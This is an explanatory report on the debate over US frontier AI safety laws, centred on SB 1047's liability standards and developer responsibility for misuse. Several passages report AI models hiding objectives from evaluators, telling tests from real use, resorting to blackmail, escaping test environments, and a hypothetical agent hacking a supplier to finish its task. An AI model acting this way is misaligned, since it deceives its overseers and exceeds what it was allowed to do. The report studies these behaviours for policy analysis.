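# Objections to mandatory frontier AI safety laws: liability, talent flight and open-source concerns

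## What frontier AI safety laws require and who objects to them

Frontier AI safety laws place legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning large-scale death, injury or damage, for example from a biological weapon made with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025, and the European Union has comparable rules. At the start of December 2026, members of Congress were circulating several proposals.

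Opponents raise three main objections. The first is that the laws define developers' duties by loose standards, such as taking "reasonable care", so a developer cannot tell in advance what it might be liable for. The second is that the cost and legal risk will drive researchers, startups and established companies to places without such laws. The third is that developers who let anyone download and alter a model cannot control what happens to it afterwards, so holding them responsible will discourage such releases.

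### Which models and developers the laws cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering questions about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose AI to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which defines these models by their "significant generality" and adds a separate tier of duties for those that carry systemic risk.

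Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested it. The usual threshold in American law is 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Reaching it would take nearly four months with 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk from a tenth of that amount.

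Some laws combine a financial threshold with the computing threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computation also cost more than $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, has no such cost test. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier developer" and gives them a few basic duties. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in combined annual revenue with its affiliates in the previous year.

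These laws target extreme harms. SB 53 covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and set its money threshold at $500 million. Other laws deal with smaller harms, such as a chatbot defaming someone or giving one patient bad medical advice.

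### The five kinds of duty

Most of these laws begin with a safety framework, the developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The plan must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer largely decides the plan's content. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has safeguards against such requests. Releasing the model without those safeguards would then violate SB 53 as well as break the company's promise.

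The second duty is testing. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. SB 53's requirement is lighter and less direct. The developer must carry out the assessments that its own framework calls for, and publish a summary of them and their results when it releases the model.

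Developers must also report serious incidents to the government, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Under SB 53, reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, lists reporting deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

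An audit checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own plan require, whereas a test examines the model itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. SB 53 doesn't require audits and only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, does make audits mandatory.

The strictest requirement is to withhold a dangerous model or shut it down. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to halt training and switch off every copy under their control. SB 53 contains neither rule. The AI Kill Switch Act brought the idea of a shutdown requirement back to Congress in July 2026. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu says the bill is meant to close a gap, since no law guarantees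 that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Other federal bills would let the government itself block a model.

Many of the laws contain further provisions, above all protection for employees who report dangers.

### Penalties, liability and open models

A developer that breaks one of these laws, for example by failing to publish its safety framework, may have to pay the state a civil penalty even if no one was harmed. Damages go to someone who was harmed, usually after a lawsuit. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack carried out with the developer's model, for instance, may sue for damages. SB 53 relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek both civil penalties and damages. For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety,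 the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $200 million of training computation, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Under a negligence rule, people owe damages for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person or firm would take in the same circumstances. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but a careful driver probably is not if the cyclist swerved into the road. Under strict liability, people owe damages however careful they were. Courts in the United States commonly apply this rule to blasting with explosives, so a demolition firm that cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for it even if it took every known precaution. SB 1047 based its central duties on reasonable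 care, which puts it much closer to negligence than to strict liability.

The objection about openness concerns a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer and can change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Meta's Llama models are examples, though Meta's licence restricts how people may use them. An open-source model also has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and stricter definitions require the code and information about the training data as well. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, comes with its weights, code and training data. People on both sides of the debate often say "open source" when they mean open weights. A derivative model is a copy of a model, or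 a version that someone has modified or trained further, and much of the argument is over how far the original developer should be responsible for derivatives.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduces SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, now lists as defunct.
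- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a month after both houses passed it. CalMatters' *SB 1047* records the bill as failed.
- August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing. It takes effect on 1 January 2026.
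- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a draft of the Great American AI Act out for discussion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts its most disputed feature in the headline; preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law.
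- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators work on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
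- 19 November 2026: Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a floor that states may build on.
- 3 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduces the MONITOR Act, in a package that Targeted News Service carried the same day.
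- 4 December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is also on the table by this date. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that this bill, SAFE AI and MONITOR would all let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

### Objectors and supporters

The sides formed over SB 1047, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* describes the opposition in the summer of 2024. Meta and Google both wrote to lawmakers against the bill, and Google warned that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, circulated a letter against the bill that more than 130 startup founders signed. Trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it, as did well-known academics including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford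 and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who also cofounded the AI company Databricks.

OpenAI joined the bill's opponents in August 2024. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) describes a letter in which OpenAI predicted that companies would leave California and asked that regulation be left to Congress. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

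Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI, and safety groups such as Encode Justice, which cosponsored the bill. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode, as the group later called itself, among that bill's sponsors, alongside the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Some in business also backed SB 1047, including several AI startups and Simon Last, a cofounder of the software company Notion, according to Brice.

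Some of the support for SB 1047 came from current and former employees of AI laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is one person's judgment about a law that never took effect, but it explains why whistleblower protection mattered so much to this group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that June, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the risks of the technology.

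Some critics think these bills don't go far enough. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the federal draft of June 2026 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Kokotajlo thought SB 1047 was a step in the right direction but insufficient.

Some of those involved have changed position since 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, and signed a milder one a year later. Anthropic criticised an early version of SB 1047, partly because it would have let the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. After amendments, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In October 2026, safety advocates criticised Anthropic over a federal bill that it had drafted and shown to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the leaked text much weaker than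 the FRONTIER Act. Within days the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites the statement in support of a bill on self-improving AI. The statement does not commit its signatories to supporting any of the laws above.

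By September 2026, the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", according to Schiff (2026) in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Schiff was preparing legislation and had reason to stress the point, but around the start of December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, did call for standards to keep people in control of AI. This is a smaller change for OpenAI than it looks, because the company's 2024 letter had already asked for federal rules and objected to a state writing them first.

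## The objection that the legal duties are too uncertain

Critics of SB 1047 argued that AI developers would find out what the bill required of them only in court. A driver can check her speed against the speed limit, but if her only duty is to drive with reasonable care, she may not learn what that meant until a court decides after a crash. ThePrint reported in August 2024 that OpenAI thought the bill would create an uncertain legal environment. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that it would "rely on standards that do not exist".

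Anthropic raised this objection in July 2024. Developers would have to write safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could then sue for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, where companies know the best practices, but in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research".

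Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The law states its main duties as open standards, such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", instead of naming specific actions.
2. AI safety has no settled technical practice that would give those words a definite meaning.
3. The penalties for getting it wrong are large.
4. So even a careful developer cannot know in advance whether it complies.
5. Developers will therefore hold back useful models and research.

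SB 1047 is a good test of the argument because lawmakers rewrote nearly every clause that the critics complained about.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

In the spring of 2024, the bill exempted developers from most of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. On 5 June lawmakers replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance". The amended text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), specifies that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August they changed the standard again, to "reasonable care". Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that they made this change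 because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

The August change was larger than it looks. Reasonable assurance is about the result, since the developer needs good grounds for believing that the model is safe enough, while reasonable care is about the developer's conduct. A laboratory might run every known test for dangerous biological knowledge and find nothing, but know that users often discover abilities that such tests miss. It would probably have taken reasonable care, but it is much less clear that it could honestly offer reasonable assurance.

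Some opponents attacked a standard that the bill never contained. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts that critics claimed developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. When they wrote, the bill already stated that it did not require certainty. Brookings thought the misreading probably still helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill. It expected the replacement, "reasonable care", to make safety less rigorous but the law more certain, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. Supporters relied heavily on this point. thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that reasonable care is the default in common law and that nobody would have to prove anything.

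That reply is right about the words, but it answers only part of the objection. Centuries of cases show how judges reason about care, but they don't settle how many weeks a company should spend testing a model for bioweapons knowledge before releasing it. In medicine, expert witnesses fill this gap by testifying to what competent doctors do, and there are many doctors to compare. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they were still working out their methods.

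The California Legislature tried to supply some of the missing content in its August amendments. The final version listed four considerations for a court: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. Similar factors had appeared in the June text, as material for model jury instructions. The comparison with other developers is the most useful, because the bill also required developers to publish their plans, with some redactions, so a company could see roughly how its own plan compared. But the considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer whose plan matched every competitor's could still lose in court. They did not amount to a liability safe harbor, which would have protected a developer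 from some lawsuits or penalties if it met stated conditions.

### "Unreasonable risk" and the duty to consider guidance

The final bill kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It did not define the phrase, and the clause containing the ban did not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but missed a danger could still have broken the ban, because the risk existed whether or not anyone had found it. A court might have avoided that result by judging reasonableness on what the developer knew or should have known. The ban's wording is still probably the best textual support for the objection, and replacing "reasonable assurance" did not fix it.

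The critics largely won the changes they wanted on outside guidance. The 5 June version required developers to "implement all covered guidance". This covered guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and a new state Frontier Model Division, plus "industry best practices", which included precautions taken by developers of comparable models. Under this wording, one company's decision to adopt an expensive precaution could have bound its rivals, and two companies with incompatible methods might each have had to adopt the other's. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a duty to "consider" guidance instead, and the final bill kept that verb. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its guidance role to the existing Government Operations Agency. A developer can satisfy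 a duty to consider guidance by reading it and recording why it followed or rejected it. The guidance had still not been written, as Anthropic had complained, but this mattered less once developers were free to depart from it.

The committee also dealt with what the California Chamber of Commerce called a "catch-22". To claim the exemption before training, a developer had to judge whether its model would have hazardous capabilities, which it could only learn by training and testing the model. The Chamber overstated the problem when it concluded that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether, since a developer could train without the exemption by accepting the full set of duties. The bill also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But the exemption was close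 to useless for a model unlike any before it, and the committee deleted it. Until August, the bill also required developers to specify their tests before training, which Calvin's overview concedes might not be possible because testing is often iterative. The amended bill instead required a general testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests before release.

### Perjury and lawsuits before any harm

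Under the June text, a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings explains that this was wrong because perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know is false. An honest but mistaken prediction about a model would not qualify. Prosecutors also rarely charge perjury, and they win convictions even more rarely. The open-ended standard would have made convictions even harder, because prosecutors would have had to show that the officer did not believe her own judgment of what was reasonable.

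The exaggeration reflected a more modest worry that an executive might have to sign for a safety judgment that some of her own staff disputed. Brookings also notes a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could exploit the clause. The August amendments removed the reference to perjury. The officer would instead have signed an unsworn statement of compliance for the attorney general, subject to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference. SB 53 went further by exempting false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

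The more serious complaint was about enforcement before harm. The June version let the attorney general seek the penalties based on a model's computing cost even if no one had been harmed, so a developer could have paid millions for an inadequate safety plan alone. After the August amendments, a developer faced those penalties only if its violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the amendments as focusing liability on events after they have happened. Brookings, which generally defended the bill, thought the change made it significantly less protective.

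Brookings slightly overstates the change when it writes that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The final text also lets the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without tying that power to harm. The June version instead required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions but not for penalties. The final text's injunction power was narrow in practice because, as Calvin points out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

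Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic still had a reservation about the bill. The Government Operations Agency could not give developers orders, but it could set binding requirements for the private auditors who would check them every year, and it might use those requirements to steer developers. Anthropic did not expect this to go badly wrong, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that parts of the bill remained "concerning or ambiguous". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" and still found substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

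### Why reasonable care is hard to calculate

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, an American judge who used it in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

SB 1047 did not mention the formula, and juries seldom work through one, but it shows that the uncertainty lies in the probability of harm. Suppose that a model might contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 billion, and that a further round of testing and safeguards would prevent the attack at a cost of $20 million. Under the formula, the developer has a duty to spend the $20 million if the probability of the attack is above 2%, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost of preventing it. If the probability is 0.1%, the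 expected loss is only $1 million, and the developer has no such duty. If it is 10%, the expected loss is $100 million, and failing to spend the money is negligent.

| Cost of the precaution | Probability at which the duty begins | Duty if P = 0.1%? | Duty if P = 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million | 2% | No | Yes |
| $200 million | 20% | No | No |

Nobody can yet measure P precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 2%. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so an analyst has to multiply several guesses together: the chance that someone attempts the attack, that the model gives decisive help, that its safeguards fail, and that the attack then succeeds. If all four guesses were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be 81 times too high or too low. A developer's own tests mostly measure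 how much the model helps and how well its safeguards work.

The simple formula also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If $20 million of testing would only lower the probability of harm from 3% to 2%, it would save $10 million in expected losses, and the developer would have no duty to pay for it. The developer therefore also has to estimate how much the precaution would reduce the risk, which may be harder than estimating the risk itself.

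Yet the table also weakens the objection. Even if P could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, a developer facing a $1 billion loss knows that it must take every effective precaution costing less than $1 million. Leaving a model's weights on a badly secured server, or ignoring an employee's report that the safeguards don't work, would be careless on any of these estimates. The duty is uncertain only for precautions costing between $1 million and $100 million. Unfortunately, many of the decisions that matter most to a company fall in that range, such as whether to delay a major release for three months.

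Larger harms justify precautions at lower probabilities. For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a $20 million precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.002%, so every estimate between 0.1% and 10% justifies it. Even at the lowest estimate, the formula would justify precautions costing up to $1 billion. The argument is then less about the exact probability and more about whether the model could contribute to such a disaster at all.

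### Whether safety evaluations can support a legal finding

Developers usually assess risk through behavioural evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and study its answers, and through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. If the results were reliable enough, they could give "unreasonable risk" a technical meaning. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the results cannot be reliable enough for the gravest risks, because a model that hides a dangerous objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. More tests of the same kind don't solve this as long as the model can recognise a test. The paper cites experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail when given conflicting goals, and distinguished tests from real use.

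The argument applies only to certain claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as adequate evidence of bias, of robustness to specified problems, and of the presence of a capability. A tester who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has shown that it can do so, but a failed attempt shows much less, since somebody with more time or better tools might succeed. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists "bounded catastrophic capability" among the things that tests can't verify, yet allows that tests are often adequate for narrow limits on capability. Most of this inconsistency is probably due to the difference between finding an ability and ruling one out.

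The paper also compares what governance documents ask for with what outside evaluators can check. In none of its seven main examples, which include SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, did evaluators routinely have enough access to check every kind of claim. SB 53 got the worst rating, which means the necessary access isn't available at scale. The ratings depend partly on judgment about what access evaluators should have, and only four of the 21 documents on the paper's full list were checked against the original legal text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet the paper says it dropped SB 1047's civil penalties, when it has penalties of its own. These weaknesses don't affect the logical point about models that hide their objectives.

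Evidence from inside a model might work better. Seth and Sankarapu report a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But a court would also need to know how common deception is. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, the probe would flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one. In another experiment, teams with tools for studying a model's internals were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Outside evaluators seldom have the access that either method needs, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to close the gap by themselves. They propose voluntary trials. If those fail, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

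One reply is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on imperfect tests and statistical bounds. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how these products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate, while frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

Much then depends on which legal standard applies. A developer can show reasonable care by using the best available tests and reporting the results honestly, even though the tests cannot prove the model safe, just as a doctor is not at fault for missing a tumour that no available scan could detect. Seth and Sankarapu similarly distinguish compliance from verification, since a company may satisfy a statute with documents and internal reviews even if nobody outside can verify the underlying claim. It would have been much harder to demonstrate reasonable assurance,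 or compliance with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A failed test would also do more to help the state prove that a developer ignored a danger than a passed test would do to clear the developer. This might tempt companies to investigate less thoroughly, which is presumably one reason SB 1047 made the rigour of the investigation count in the developer's favour.

### Fixed rules or open standards

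A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing fixed rules, such as a list of tests and the score a model must achieve on each. SB 1047 contained many fixed rules. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and required them to hire an auditor every year and to keep a model's safety plan for five years after they stopped offering the model. These duties are clear, so the objection applies only to the core of the bill.

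Fixed rules about safety itself would go out of date quickly. The committee acknowledged in its June analysis that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's computing threshold might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that models above the threshold might prove harmless. SB 1047 required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which the federal government replaced with a differently named body in 2025. Developers also tend to train for any test with a published pass mark, and a higher score does not always mean a safer model.

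The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's requirements were "vague and impractical", whereas Anthropic found the proposed Frontier Model Division's guidance too inflexible for a technology at such an early stage. Both complaints follow from the lack of settled practice, and adding detail to the statute to satisfy the Chamber would have made Anthropic's concern worse. Anthropic (2024) recognised this difficulty in its August letter to Newsom, treating the youth of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but also valuing the incentive that the bill gave companies to develop better safety plans.

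SB 1047 addressed this uncertainty by requiring each developer to write its own specific rules for meeting the law's general duty of care. The safety plan had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. A developer could therefore know whether it was following its plan, but it could not be sure that a court would find the plan good enough. SB 53 later kept the written plan but dropped the general duty of care, which removed most of this uncertainty and much of the obligation.

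Supporters can reply that open standards become clearer with use, as agencies issue guidance, auditors identify failings and courts decide cases. Annual audits would have helped most, since the auditor had to list any violations and recommend improvements, which would have warned a developer well before a lawsuit. But audits and penalties were to begin on 1 January 2026, a year before the Government Operations Agency's deadline for issuing its first regulations. Court decisions would have come more slowly still. The August amendments limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. This protected developers from being sued over a disputed safety plan, but it also removed most of the cases in which a court could have explained what a good plan looks like.

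Delaying legislation until the science is settled also carries risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of SB 53 that if capabilities jumped suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to limit the damage.

### Whether developers would hold back useful work

An uncertain standard can lead a company to take precautions that help no one. Suppose a developer could spend an extra $10 million on reports and reviews that make its model no safer but lower the chance of a court finding a violation from 40% to 10%. If the state always sues and the penalty is $60 million, as it could be for a repeat violation, the extra spending reduces the developer's expected penalties by $18 million, which is more than it costs. Cancelling a useful product for the same reason could also make financial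 sense.

Suppose that under the August amendments the state can collect the penalty only after harm or an imminent threat. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected saving falls from $18 million to $360,000. Adding $1 billion in damages to the penalty raises the saving to about $6.4 million, which is still less than the wasteful precautions cost, and the developer may face much of that exposure under existing tort law. With other numbers the developer might still overspend, especially if it feared a far larger loss. But the incentive to overspend is much weaker than under the June text, and the incentive to take effective precautions is weaker for the same reason.

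The objection is therefore right that reasonable care and the release ban were open standards, but the bill's reporting and record-keeping duties were not. Its strongest premise is that technical practice was missing, particularly for costly precautions and for claims that a model has no hidden objectives. The complaint about large penalties was fair for the June text, but in the final bill they applied only after harm or an imminent threat. A careful developer could have known that it met many of its duties, but could not have been certain about a borderline decision to release a powerful model. The prediction that developers would hold back useful work is the weakest part of the objection. It is plausible for the early versions of the bill and less so for the final one, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody could observe how companies would have behaved under it.

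## Whether a developer should answer for harm done with or by its model

Even a developer that knows exactly how much care the law requires could object that somebody else did the harm. The strength of that objection depends on whether a user misused the model, a third party modified it and then did damage, or the model caused harm that nobody ordered while working as an agent. An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

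In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer was careless, whether the carelessness made a difference to the outcome, and whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. It also asks whether someone's later act, which lawyers call an intervening act, was independent enough to shift responsibility to that person.

### When a user misuses the model

Critics of SB 1047 often compared models to general-purpose tools. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research group Google Brain, pointed out in 2024 that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves.

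The comparison is a serious argument because a toolmaker can't know what each customer intends, nearly all customers are harmless, and a safeguard strong enough to stop the rare criminal will get in everyone else's way. Courts have often accepted this reasoning. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued ICI Explosives over the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1998 because it regarded the bombers' crime as an intervening act that the manufacturer could not have foreseen.

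But courts are less likely to excuse a defendant when the crime is what a precaution should have prevented. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had designed cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Boeing had not helped the hijackers, but one purpose of the doors was to keep intruders out.

A frontier developer's position is usually closer to Boeing's than to ICI's. It tests its models for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee this kind of misuse.

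Causation is harder for the victim to prove. If a model gave an attacker instructions he could have copied from a textbook, the developer's carelessness may have made no difference. SB 1047's final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The exclusion would matter less for a model that writes the attack code, tests it and fixes the errors, since few people could get that help from a textbook.

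The motor comparison also fits some models better than others. A company that sells a motor may never see it again, whereas OpenAI handles every request to ChatGPT and can refuse it, record it or close the account. A developer that publishes its weights is closer to the motor company. So it would be hard to justify making developers pay for every crime that involves a model, but a developer has a much weaker excuse if it left out an affordable safeguard against a danger it had identified.

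### When someone modifies the model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train them to stop refusing, often cheaply. The original developer can then object that the harmful version was not its product.

A New York case from 1980 supports this view. A factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In a 1998 case, a meat grinder had injured a teenager after somebody removed its safety guard. But here the same court held that the manufacturer, Hobart, could be liable for failing to warn people about using the grinder without the guard.

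Neither case fits AI neatly. A warning does little good when the person removing the safeguard wants the model to be dangerous. The developer's responsibility should also depend on what the modification added. If the model already contained the knowledge needed to make a pathogen and the modifier only removed its refusals, the developer supplied the dangerous ability. The developer's responsibility is much weaker if the modifier trained the model on laboratory data that the developer never had, because the developer then supplied little more than general competence.

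Victims would still have a practical reason to sue the original developer, because whoever modified the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. That explains why developers worry about such lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the developers are at fault.

### When an agent causes harm that nobody ordered

When a model itself causes harm, there may be no criminal to blame. The developer's best objection is that nobody could have predicted the particular act, because training does not produce instructions that an engineer can read and correct. Holding the developer liable anyway would amount to strict liability.

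Courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the general type of harm, not exactly how it would occur. A developer whose agents have already broken out of test environments can foresee another escape, even if it can't predict which computer they will attack. The agent's decision also probably doesn't count as an intervening act, because that doctrine shifts responsibility to another person and a model is not a legal person. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

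Responsibility is less clear when a customer deploys the agent than in the developer's own tests, where there is no customer to share the blame. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to find out why a supplier's prices have risen, and the agent hacks into the supplier's computers to read its accounts. The retailer didn't ask for a break-in, but may have given the agent more access and less supervision than the job needed. The developer may have known that its agents sometimes hacked systems to finish a task. A jury could find both at fault and divide the damages between them.

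### What developers already face without a safety statute

Developers could be held liable even before legislatures began writing AI safety laws. Plaintiffs can use several older kinds of claim, though each has gaps.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses |
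| Product liability | A defect in the product caused injury or damage | Courts have not settled whether a model is a product |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | States disagree about how far the claim reaches |
| Unfair competition | The business acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively | In California, private plaintiffs cannot recover damages |

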